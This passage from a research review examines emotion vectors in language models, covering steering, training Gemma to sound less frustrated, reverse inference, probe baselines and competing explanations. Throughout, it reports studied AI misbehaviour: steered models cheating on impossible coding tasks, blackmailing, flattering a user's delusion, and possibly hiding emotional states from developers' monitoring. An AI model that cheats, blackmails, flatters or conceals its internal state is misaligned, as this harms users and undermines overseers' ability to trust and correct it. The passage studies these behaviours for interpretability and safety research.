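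Jeong concludes that these differences in behaviour arise outside the emotion representations that the models share. Because behaviour differs while the representations stay similar, the result does not supply the missing half of a double dissociation. It is also weaker evidence than an experiment on one model.

Qwen and Llama differ in size, architecture and training data, and any of these could explain their behaviour. Steering a single model avoids this problem. Jeong changed nothing inside either model, so the comparison cannot show whether emotion vectors influence compliance.

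The correlation also compares how the models arrange the emotions, not how active any emotion was during the tests. Even if Qwen and Llama arranged them identically, the fear vector could have been strongly active in Qwen and only weakly active in Llama while the user was arguing with them.

Other pairs of models are similar too. Among the chat versions of the five model families with well-developed emotion vectors, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. Because the correlation is high for almost every pair of models, it is unlikely to show why two of them behave differently.

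The result also depends on how researchers extract the vectors. Jeong extracted them by having the models read short passages. Vectors extracted from text a model writes itself can be arranged quite differently, and for Mistral 7B the correlation between the two methods was only 0.09.

### Training a model to sound less frustrated

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) report the clearest change in emotional wording. They gave models from several developers impossible number puzzles and other questions, and repeatedly told the models that their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10.

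Google's Gemma-3-27B expressed much more distress than most models. After eight turns of an impossible puzzle, more than 70% of its conversations scored at least 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Some replies turned into capital letters and rows of sad faces.

To reduce this, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. They assembled 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated response to the same puzzle. Gemma generated the calm responses after being given reassurance such as "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems." The researchers removed the reassurance before training.

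Across all tests, the share of replies scoring at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3%. The effect extended to factual questions and matters of opinion, although the training pairs contained only number puzzles. Training on calm responses without frustrated ones for contrast did not work.

The trained model did as well as the original on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding, which is evidence that the training changed emotional wording without affecting ability. But a model with the same abilities could still make different choices. For example, it could be less likely to cheat on an impossible puzzle, refuse to continue or delete a user's files. Soligo and colleagues did not score any such choices, so their experiment cannot show that emotionally driven behaviour stayed the same.

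A reply could contain emotional wording and still get a low score. One of the calm training responses scored 0 but includes the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." A count of emotional words would have picked up this language.

After the training, Gemma could still write distressed text. When the researchers started it partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations scored at least 5. The training made Gemma much less likely to begin such a reply but did not reliably help it recover.

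### Did the training remove the frustration or hide it?

Soligo and colleagues worried that training a model not to express emotion might leave the underlying state in place. A model that stayed angry with a user but no longer sounded angry could act on the anger unpredictably, and people would have less warning. So they examined Gemma's internals in two ways.

First, they repeated the training but allowed only some layers to change. They call these experiments finetuning ablations, although they didn't remove any part of the model. Training only the layers from 40 onwards had little effect on expressed frustration, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training every layer.

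If the training had only taught Gemma to choose calmer words at the last moment, changing the late layers should have been enough. The result suggests that the training acted earlier in the computation. However, the middle layers may help plan the style of a reply, so an effect there need not involve an emotional state.

Second, the researchers measured emotion in the activations directly. They applied the model's final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, to earlier layers and looked at the scores for about 1,200 words associated with six basic emotions. For each emotion, they calculated

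emotion score = average of (word's score − its usual score) / its usual standard deviation

using ordinary conversations to find the usual values. They also subtracted the general rise and fall that unrelated words shared.

In one long, frustrated conversation, anger in the original Gemma averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. When the researchers ran the same text through the trained model, none of its negative emotions rose above 0.2. Across 12 frustrated conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 in the original model's layers and 0.5 in the trained model's. Because both models processed the same words, calmer text cannot explain the difference.

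These results show an association, since expressed frustration and the internal readings both fell. They are evidence against the idea that the training changed only Gemma's wording.

The internal measure still depends partly on wording, because it tracks how strongly the activations favour emotion words, even in layers well before the output. Training that made Gemma less likely to use those words could lower the reading without removing whatever might affect its choices. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the emotion in a text is the only standard for comparison.

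They think concealment is unlikely in Gemma, partly because its incoherent breakdowns suggest that it cannot manage its outputs strategically. They worry more about capable models, and especially about training that removes emotion from a model's written reasoning, where developers might otherwise notice a problem.

### Feelings on paper and choices in a game

Other experiments have compared models' self-reports with their choices. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. The models then rated how pleasant and intense the emotion was. The ratings differed from neutral in roughly the expected ways, although two of the six models tended to confuse anger with sadness.

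Four of the other models then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money. On average, the imagined emotions did not significantly change which decks the models chose.

This looks like a change in self-report with no change in behaviour, although in some combinations of model and game set-up, anger made the model less sensitive to losses or led it to settle on a few decks too early. The model may also have rated the imagined scene instead of its own state, because the researchers asked for the emotion "expressed". They took the ratings before the game, so any emotion could have faded over 100 draws.

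Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found an apparent dissociation that depended on how they asked the question. They had ten models rate how it would feel to win or lose up to £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale, but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. When the models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, this asymmetry largely disappeared.

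Marks and Vollberg decline to treat their results as evidence that the models' reported feelings and choices draw on different values, because the two were measured in different contexts. A choice always involves a comparison, whereas the models had rated each outcome separately. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, one no longer rated gains as more intense than losses, and the other rated losses as slightly more intense. Researchers who compare a language model's self-reports with its behaviour need to match the context of the two measures as well as their difficulty.

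Reported emotion and behaviour can also go together. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that when models could pay to punish an unfair division of money in a game, their emotion ratings correlated with their decisions to punish, even after allowing for the cost. This does not show that the emotion caused the punishment, since the unfair division could have produced both.

### Emotion steering in small-model games

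Steering can change decisions too, but not consistently. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models towards six emotions while they played games about cooperation, trust, bargaining and bidding. They measured the size of the effect as

shift = average of |steered choice − unsteered choice| / range of possible choices

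A second measure kept the sign of each change, counting it as positive if the choice moved in the direction that studies of people would predict. These are averages across the games and emotions when the models reasoned before choosing:

| Model | Shift with emotion vectors | Shift with a random vector | Human-like shift with emotion vectors | Human-like shift with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
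| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

In all 23 models compared, emotion vectors changed choices no more than a random vector did, so the size of the shift is poor evidence that emotion affects decisions. The direction of the shift is more informative. In Qwen and Llama, emotion vectors produced a small human-like tendency that the random vector did not. In Gemma, they changed many choices but in no consistent direction.

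The model's human-like shift also depended on the task. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the shift was 0.320 when it had to accept or reject another player's offer. In a game that tempts players to keep bidding to avoid a loss, the shift was −0.014, slightly opposite to what people would do.

Lin and colleagues tested self-reports separately from the games, in the Qwen2.5 models. They steered one layer at a time, at strengths of up to 80, and asked the model which of seven labels described its current emotion. In the games, they steered a third of the layers together, at strengths of up to 1.5. The two sets of results therefore cannot show whether the same intervention changed choices but not self-reports, or the reverse.

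In the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning, longer reasoning contained more emotion words, and steering changed the choices more when the reasoning was longer. This is an association, and length itself could explain part of it, since longer reasoning has more room for emotion words and more opportunities to reach a different decision.

A measure that rises and then falls can mislead here too. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B along three dimensions of emotion: pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally rose at moderate settings and fell at extreme ones. As it falls, accuracy must pass through its original value at some setting. If emotional wording kept increasing throughout, an experimenter who tested only that setting would see a change in wording but not in accuracy.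 Sun and colleagues did not score emotional wording, so they could not check for this.

### Do the two halves make a double dissociation?

No experiment described so far demonstrates a double dissociation between emotional wording and behaviour in a single language model. It would require two interventions on the same model, scored on the same two measures, with a crossover. The existing experiments leave different parts of this comparison blank:

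| Model and intervention | Emotional wording | Self-report or internal reading | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, steered towards desperation | Calm in a published sample, but not scored | Not compared | More cheating |
| Qwen2.5-32B, steered along the pain direction | More self-deprecating | Self-report unchanged | More harmful choices |
| Qwen3.5-4B, given impersonal reassurance | Not scored | Several probes shifted | No clear change |
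| Gemma-3-27B, trained on 280 pairs | Much less frustration | Internal emotion scores fell | Ability unchanged, emotional choices not scored |
| Four small models, given imagined scenes | Not scored | Self-ratings shifted | No significant change on average |

The Claude and Gemma results do not together establish a double dissociation, because nobody scored Claude's wording and Gemma's unchanged measure is problem-solving, not cheating. Even with complete scores, the two models could differ in how readily they use emotional language or how easily they give up. The pairing would then show a difference between the models, not between wording and behaviour.

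Studies of emotional writing do not show whether emotional wording can change while behaviour stays the same. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two models that Ferrara also tested, but evaluated only how emotional their text became.

The open-weight Qwen models come closer to a double dissociation between self-report and behaviour. Pain steering changed the larger model's choices but not its reports. Strong fear steering often made the smaller model report fear, while fear steering hardly affected the larger model's choice between the photographs and the lamp. These results come from two models and separate experiments; they would resemble a double dissociation if they came from one model at matching doses.

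Gemma would suit a direct test of wording and behaviour. Researchers could give the original and trained versions the same impossible puzzles, with an option to submit a false solution, and score both the frustration in each reply and the rate of cheating. If only the frustration changed, they would need a second intervention, perhaps a steering vector, that changed cheating but not frustration to show a double dissociation.

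A quicker test may be possible with Claude. In the blackmail scenario, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering against nervousness increased blackmail while the model sounded confident, and that steering towards sadness reduced blackmail. If the sad transcripts also contain more emotional wording than the confident ones, the two interventions produce a crossover in one model. Raters could check this by scoring both sets of transcripts without knowing which steering produced them.

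## Can an emotional state be inferred from an active emotion vector?

An emotional state can't be inferred from an active emotion vector alone. An active desperation vector is good evidence that a language model is representing desperation, but the desperation might belong to the user or to a character in a story. To infer that the model itself is desperate, researchers would need to know how often the vector is active when the model is not desperate, and they have no independent way to identify those cases. Neuroscientists face a milder form of this problem when they interpret brain scans.

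### Reasoning backwards from activity

In a typical brain-imaging experiment, researchers give people a task that should engage some mental process and look for areas that become active. In reverse inference, they start with activity in an area and infer which mental process is taking place. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, remarked that nearly every imaging paper did this, including his own. In one study he describes, the striatum, deep in the brain, became active when players in an economic game punished others who had let them down. The researchers inferred that the players found it rewarding to punish them.

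The inference is not logically valid, because something other than reward might activate the striatum. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. For an emotion vector, the rule is

P(state | active) = P(active | state) × P(state) / [P(active | state) × P(state) + P(active | no state) × P(no state)]

Suppose a model has a certain state in 20% of cases, and a vector is active in 90% of those cases and 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 cases, the vector is active in 180 of the 200 with the state and 240 of the 800 without it. The probability of the state when the vector is active is therefore 180/420, or about 43%.

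The result depends heavily on selectivity, which is how much more often the vector is active with the state than without it:

| How often the vector is active without the state | Probability of the state when the vector is active |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 1% | 96% |

In the first row, the vector is equally common with and without the state, so seeing it changes nothing.

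Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to estimate how selective Broca's area is for language. The area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that did not. If a task is equally likely to involve language or not, seeing activity there raises the probability that it does from 50% to 69%, which is weak evidence by a common convention.

### Two defences of reverse inference

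Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed calculating the probabilities for one task at a time, because a brain area that responds to many things across all experiments may respond to only one of them in a particular task. If half of programming tasks produced the state, and the vector in the example were active in only 10% of those that didn't, the probability of the state when the vector is active would rise from 43% to 90%. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted this analysis but replied that researchers rarely have earlier data from such a similar task, since they usually resort to reverse inference when they don't know what to expect.

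The philosopher Edouard Machery offered a different defence, which Calzavarini and Cevolani summarise in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. He would leave out the prior probability and ask only which hypothesis the activity favours. In the example, activity is 90% likely with the state and 30% likely without it, so it favours the state by three to one. This avoids guessing how common emotional states are in language models, but it doesn't show how probable the state is.

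Both defences still require the two percentages. Poldrack could estimate them for Broca's area because he knew which experiments involved language. Researchers can sort texts by the emotions they describe, but not by whether a model was in an emotional state while processing them. They can therefore measure how selective a vector is for emotional content, but not for an emotional state.

The inference also depends on which alternatives are considered. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used a database of imaging studies to argue that activity in one part of the cingulate cortex indicates pain. Critics objected that they had compared pain with only three other groups of terms, so pain might have been the best match only because the list was short. A similar objection applies to inferring an emotion because its vector is the most active of 171, since the model might be representing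 something not on the list, such as urgency or task difficulty.

Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish this strong use of reverse inference, which treats the best explanation as justified, from a weak use that only suggests hypotheses to test. The weak use is easier to defend. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues saw the desperation reading rise as Claude's honest solutions to the impossible programming task kept failing, and fall after the cheating solution passed the tests. That gave them a reason to try steering with the vector.

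### How Anthropic built and checked the vectors

Anthropic computed each of its 171 emotion vectors by averaging the model's activations on stories about one emotion, then subtracting the average across all the emotions. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, so the subtraction should have removed most of the differences due to topic.

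Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in neutral dialogues, although the main findings held without this step. Most of the readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The researchers then checked the vectors on a large collection of documents, and the passages that activated each vector most strongly matched its emotion. The desperation vector made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, while the sadness vector did the same for "grief" and "lonely". The vectors were also active when a prompt described a fitting situation without naming the emotion.

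A stricter test changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. The emotion readings varied as the dose went from safe to dangerous. In another version, the user said they felt great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asked for help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the dangerous 8,000-milligram dose, and the difference peaked just before Claude's reply.

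Negation gave a similar result. In the early layers, a positive emotion word produced a similar reading whether the user claimed or denied having the feeling. By the late layers, the reading for denials had dropped almost to zero.

### Could word associations explain the readings?

Some of this evidence might reflect only which words tend to occur together. A story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief, even if none of them contains the word "grief". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this explanation with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". He represented each story as the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order.

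Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with Anthropic's prompt and a small Qwen model. He built emotion vectors from some of the stories and tested them on stories about new topics. The vectors ranked a story about the right emotion above a story about a different one 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method separated Tagliabue and colleagues' sentences about pain from their control sentences 85% to 88% of the time.

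A probe's ability to identify the emotion in a story is therefore weak evidence that a model has done more than associate words. The dose prompts are stronger evidence, because in an average of fixed word vectors, changing 1,000 to 8,000 has the same effect whether the sentence is about a painkiller or a salary. Claude's later layers must have combined the number with its context to represent the danger. Barenholtz also notes that his baseline does not address experiments in which changing a representation changes behaviour.

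### What counts as active?

A vector's activation varies by degree, so researchers have to decide how high a reading must be to count as active, and the usual reading on ordinary text matters to that decision. *Gemotions*, a project that repeated Anthropic's method on Google's Gemma 4 31B, measured all 171 vectors on 5,000 samples from a large text collection and 5,000 from chat logs. "Desperate" had the third-highest average in both, behind "reflective" and "lonely".

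A positive reading on the desperation vector is weak evidence of desperation unless researchers compare it with the vector's usual level. Subtracting the average across emotions sets the zero point at the average emotional story. Ordinary chats can differ from those stories in ways unrelated to desperation, so they can give positive readings even though they are probably not very desperate. When Sofroniew and colleagues analysed the blackmail scenario, they compared each reading with the average over more than 6,000 transcripts and expressed the difference in standard deviations.

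### Whose emotion is it?

Even a reading well above normal may not be about the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those a good reply would express. One user cheerfully shared a fact about ancient honey, and another planned to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. The readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those just before the reply (correlation 0.11).

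Vector readings taken just before Claude's reply correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional content (0.87) than readings taken at the end of the user's message (0.59). The vector therefore reflects the emotion relevant to the text that comes next. That is usually the assistant's emotion when the assistant is about to speak, but the reading for a character's emotion rises again when the text returns to that character.

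The researchers also built vectors from dialogues in which each speaker had a different emotion. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly orthogonal set for the other participant's. Both sets were much the same whether the speakers were a human and an AI assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2". The original vectors, built from stories, were closer to the set for the current speaker.

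This result suits what Henson (2006) calls forward inference, in which researchers use qualitatively different patterns of activity to decide between theories. The two sets of directions count against the theory that Claude represents each emotion in the same way no matter who has it. They also count against the theory that these vectors are specific to the assistant, because Claude uses them for any speaker. Sofroniew and colleagues could not rule out that their method missed other representations that are specific to the assistant.

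Some activations do relate to the assistant's situation. The "surprised" vector became active when a user referred to an attachment that wasn't there, and the "desperate" vector when Claude noticed how much of its token budget it had used. No human in these transcripts expressed the emotion. But a model could produce the same activations by representing what a character in the assistant's position would feel.

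### The search for a lasting state

People's emotions often last for a while, whereas these vectors mostly reflect the current or upcoming phrase. Earlier text can still affect the readings for that phrase. When a user described a coming anniversary party, happiness readings in the late layers differed depending on whether the user had just said that the marriage was going well or badly. This influence is different from a signal that stays active throughout a conversation.

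Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a signal directly. They generated dialogues in which a preamble described a character's emotion, and the character then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. They trained one probe on all these conditions to identify which of 15 emotions the character had, and tested it on held-out dialogues. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

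| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 71% |
| Emotion hidden | 76% |
| Emotion unexpressed, neutral topic | 39% |
| Emotion unexpressed, character writing a story | 76% |
| Emotion unexpressed, character discussing other people | 83% |

These figures may not mean that the model keeps track of a character's emotion even when the character does not show it, because the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. When they ran it on a large collection of natural documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. Testing on the held-back dialogues could not reveal the problem because they came from the same process and would have shared those quirks.

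This failure does not rule out a lasting emotional state in Claude. The state might take a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The model might also store the relevant information with earlier tokens and retrieve it through its attention heads when needed. A character could then behave consistently over a long conversation without any emotion vector remaining active. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether that difference from human emotion matters.

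### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so a standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed related to the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for studying neural networks can produce similar illusions, including apparently meaningful results from networks with random weights.

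In one experiment in the paper, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of BERT, an early language model, on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than probes on these copies at any layer, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

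A probe can succeed on a random network because the network scrambles its input without erasing it. The activations still differ between a review containing "awful" and one containing "superb", and the probe can use that difference to learn which words are positive, even though the network has not learned this.

To test a result against random networks, researchers run the whole analysis on each of *B* random copies and count how many, *k*, do at least as well as the trained model. The *p*-value is

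*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies matched an emotion probe's accuracy, *p* would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to meet the usual 0.05 threshold if none of them matches the trained model.

Different baselines address different explanations:

| Baseline | What it means if the trained model does better |
|---|---|
| The same activations with shuffled emotion labels | The probe found a real relation between activations and emotions |
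| The same network with all its weights randomised | Training contributed to the result |
| The trained word embeddings with the later layers randomised | The later layers added something to what the embeddings contained |
| Static word embeddings from another source | The model used more than those fixed word associations |

The third baseline made a large difference in another of the paper's experiments, which predicted the locations of places from their names. The word embeddings of Pythia, a small model, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did only modestly better than the random ones.

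Beating these four baselines can show that a model learned to represent emotion, but not whose emotion it represents. A model that learned to track characters' feelings in novels could beat all four.

### What steering adds

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes two claims that brain researchers often confuse. Accurate decoding supports the predictive claim that activity is a reliable sign of a mental process, as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but not the functional claim that the activity is the mechanism that carries out the process.

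In Ferrara's experiment on self-report, a probe could tell all five conditions apart with at least 94% accuracy, but the models' answers almost never reflected that information.

Steering tests the functional claim because researchers change the vector and measure the effect on behaviour. Steering with the desperation vector changed Claude's rates of cheating and blackmail, so the vector can influence behaviour. In the preference experiment, Claude without steering tended to prefer activities that produced a high "blissful" reading and avoid those that produced a high "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, the strength of the relation between a vector's reading and Claude's preferences closely predicted how much steering with that vector changed those preferences (a correlation of 0.85). This makes it less likely that steering worked through an artificial effect unrelated to the vectors' normal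 role.

The blackmail scenario shows a similar link. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of it 50 times each. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher desperation readings before Claude had written any reasoning, so its own words could not have caused those readings. With only six versions, however, some other difference between the prompts could explain both the readings and the blackmail.

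The effect may also vary between models. The *Gemotions* project found that Gemma blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with added desperation, 91% with reduced calm and 82% with added calm. The project treats these differences as evidence of a causal influence, but with 100 trials per condition, even the gap between 82% and 91% could be due to chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

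Steering cannot show that the model itself was in the emotional state, even when the effect is large. Adding a desperation vector might make Claude assess its situation as more desperate, much as a more alarming prompt would. In the dose experiment, activation of the "terrified" vector rose during a message from a user who felt great, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpreted this as the model's assessment of the danger. Zhou's earthquake study also supports this explanation, since fear steering worked mainly by changing how the model described the buildings.

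Researchers could use the two sets of speaker directions in a further test, steering Claude during the impossible programming task with the direction for the current speaker's desperation in some runs and the other participant's in others. They would choose doses that disrupt the model equally. If only the current speaker's direction increased cheating, the effect would depend on whose desperation the model represented. If both directions increased it equally, representing either participant's desperation might be enough to increase cheating.

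## Which results do mimicry and internal-state accounts predict differently?

Dissociations between wording and behaviour can be evidence against surface mimicry, but they do little to distinguish the other accounts from each other. A model that simulates an emotional character and a model with an emotion-like state of its own could both produce any of the basic patterns. It is more informative to change the model's activations while keeping the text identical, or to check whether an effect persists after the topic changes. Even with these tests, character simulation and a momentary state are very hard to tell apart.

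### The strongest version of each account

Surface mimicry is most convincing as an explanation of tone, since a model may not need any representation of guilt to write an apology. Sofroniew and colleagues began their study with the possibility that apparent emotions are "shallow pattern-matching". Barenholtz's results make this more plausible, since he could tell emotional stories apart using averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order. On the mimicry account, emotion can affect a model's choices only through the words already in the text.

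The character version comes mainly from the role-play view of Shanahan and colleagues. As Sofroniew and colleagues summarise it, a chatbot is a simulator that maintains a range of possible characters, some more probable than others. A character can have goals, keep secrets and lose its temper, and the model must represent the character's emotions to predict what it will do next. Some evidence suggests that models have this ability before any training as an assistant. Emotion readings taken just before a reply in Claude's pretrained version correlated with those in the finished model at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones.

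Sofroniew and colleagues agree that Claude's emotion vectors are part of how it models characters, but they object to calling this "just" simulation. Claude does all its work by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes the character's choices also shapes what Claude does. They suggest that an apparently lasting mood may come from similar emotion concepts being reactivated at each step. Their position combines character simulation with a momentary state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* is more cautious and argues that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

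A persistent state would be closer to ordinary human emotion and could affect unrelated decisions. Sofroniew and colleagues failed to find one in Claude. They think persistence may be the wrong requirement for a transformer, the type of network behind these models, because it can access earlier text.

Goldenberg and Gross set a higher standard for any internal-state account. They argue that emotions have two functions. One is to interpret a situation by judging whether it is new, whether it matters, who caused it and whether anything can be done about it. Because people can judge the same event differently, it can frighten one person and excite another. The other is to reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation while the emotion lasts. Guilt, for example, motivates people to make amends.

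They think Claude partly meets the first condition but not the second, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. They do not require a body or conscious feeling. They think even a group of people can have collective fear if its attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

Goldenberg and Gross's argument from fixed structure is weaker than it looks. A transformer's attention heads weight earlier words differently depending on the input, so fear could narrow a model's attention without changing its structure, though Anthropic's experiments did not test this. Goldenberg and Gross regard the vectors as learned concepts partly because Claude's fear vector is consistent, whereas the same human emotion has variable patterns of brain activity. But each of Anthropic's vectors is an average over many stories, and an average can be stable even when individual cases vary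 widely.

### What each account predicts about wording and behaviour

The table below covers an intervention such as steering, assuming both measures are sensitive enough to detect a change. "Absorbed" means the account can explain the result only with an added assumption.

| Result | Surface mimicry | Character simulation | Momentary state | Persistent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and behaviour both change | Absorbed: the action follows from the emotional words | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
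| Only behaviour changes | Excluded | Absorbed: the character hides the feeling or has no reason to mention it | Absorbed: the state is too weak to affect wording, or something blocks its route to wording | Absorbed: as for a momentary state |
| Only wording changes | Predicted | Absorbed: the character is pretending | Absorbed: the intervention changed the wording without changing the state | Absorbed: as for a momentary state |
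| Double dissociation | Excluded | Absorbed: one intervention changes the feeling and the other changes its display | Absorbed: wording and behaviour depend on the state through separate routes | Absorbed: as for a momentary state |

The last two columns match because none of the four results involves time. The character column lists the same predictions with different explanations. Only surface mimicry makes different predictions.

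In one of Anthropic's experiments, wording and behaviour changed together. Claude normally disagreed politely with a user who believed his paintings predicted the future. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered it towards "loving", it called the paintings "a profound gift" and encouraged the belief. Surface mimicry can explain this result if agreement tends to follow affectionate words. To test this, researchers could start an unsteered reply with the same affectionate words and check whether Claude then agrees.

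A defender of surface mimicry might also challenge the "excluded" verdicts by arguing that code is text too, so a model that cheats while its prose stays calm may be copying the code of programmers under pressure. But the model would then need some internal representation of pressure that makes dishonest code more likely while leaving the prose calm. That explanation goes beyond copied wording and is hard to distinguish from character simulation.

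Absorbing a result has a cost, which we can express as a probability. If an account can produce the result only with an added assumption, then

P(result | account) = P(assumption | account) × P(result | account and assumption)

Suppose a desperate character has a 50% chance of hiding its feelings, and an 80% chance of cheating calmly if it does. The character version then gives calm cheating a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Suppose the momentary version also gives it 0.40, while surface mimicry gives it 0.05, to allow for errors in measuring the wording. With these invented figures, observing calm cheating would favour the character version over surface mimicry by eight to one, but would not favour it over the momentary version. Independent evidence that the character was hiding something could help distinguish those two.

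### Can a simulated character hide its feelings?

People can hide their emotions, so a good simulation of a person should be able to do the same. If so, a case where a model's behaviour changes but its wording doesn't is evidence only against surface mimicry and the simplest internal-state account, in which the state always shows in the text.

The blackmail scenario gives some support to this argument. The model reasoned urgently in a scratchpad it had been told nobody else would see, then wrote a careful email. Someone hiding desperation would also stay composed in public.

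But hidden feelings could explain almost any calm text, so that explanation needs independent evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues provide some in an appendix on "emotion deflection vectors". They generated dialogues in which a character has one emotion but displays another. In one, Cameron has missed a promotion and is desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the successful candidate will do well. The researchers paired each of 15 hidden emotions with 14 displayed ones and generated 100 dialogues per pair, or 21,000 dialogues. They then averaged the activations for each hidden emotion and subtracted the overall average.

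In ordinary documents, the resulting vectors became active when someone denied or avoided an emotion that the situation suggested. The anger deflection vector, for example, became active on phrases such as "I am not angry". These vectors had little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. They were somewhat closer to the vectors for the emotions that people display instead, but a mixture of displayed emotions does not explain them. When the researchers removed the directions that account for 99% of the variation among the ordinary emotion vectors, the deflection vectors kept about 80% of their length.

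Steering showed that denying an emotion differs from not having it. In one prompt, David is furious about his wife's infidelity and a friend offers to help. Without steering, Claude had him say, "I'm so angry I could kill her." Steered towards anger deflection, it had him say only that he was hurt and had thought the marriage was good. Subtracting the ordinary anger vector instead led Claude to have David say he was very happy.

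The deflection vectors also responded to Claude's own situation. When users insulted Claude, it replied calmly, and the anger deflection vector was active while the ordinary anger vector was not. When users described an injustice to other people, such as guards withholding water from refugees, Claude expressed its negative reaction, and the deflection vector stayed inactive. In a blackmail transcript, the anger deflection vector became more active as Claude drafted its calm threat.

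These results show that Claude represents emotions that a speaker is not expressing, which makes the assumption of a hidden emotion more plausible. They do not show that a hidden emotion caused the blackmail. Steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often Claude blackmailed. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that if the anger deflection vector were a hidden form of anger, strong steering with it should have made blackmail more common. But strong steering with the ordinary anger vector did not make blackmail more common either. A lack of effect from the desperation deflection vector would be more informative, because the ordinary desperation vector greatly increased blackmail.

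It is also unclear what some deflection vectors represent. The desperation deflection vector was active when Claude worked through math and programming problems, and when it tried one word after another in a puzzle about letter values, though nobody in those texts was obviously hiding anything. Some deflection vectors also responded to strong praise, which the researchers could not explain.

The best place to look for concealment is the run where Claude cheated calmly while steered towards desperation. If the assistant was hiding desperation, its deflection vector should be more active in that run than in honest attempts at the same problem, and ablating the vector should make the wording more desperate. If neither happened, defenders of the character version would need another assumption, such as that programmers seldom mention their feelings while they work.

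### Does a double dissociation leave room for a common source?

A double dissociation between wording and behaviour would not rule out a common source, as a simple model shows. Suppose that emotional wording *w* and behaviour *b* both depend on a state *s*:

*w* = *as* + *u*

*b* = *cs* + *v*

Here *a* and *c* measure how strongly the state affects each output, and *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects the wording and the behaviour, respectively. Intervening on *u* changes only the wording and intervening on *v* changes only the behaviour, so the two interventions together produce a double dissociation whatever the values of *a* and *c*.

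By the same reasoning, defenders of an internal state can't use the double dissociation as evidence for a common source. The result looks exactly the same if *a* and *c* are both zero and the state does nothing, so they need other evidence.

One place to look is the way wording and behaviour vary together across ordinary prompts. If *s*, *u* and *v* vary independently, then

Cov(*w*, *b*) = *ac* Var(*s*)

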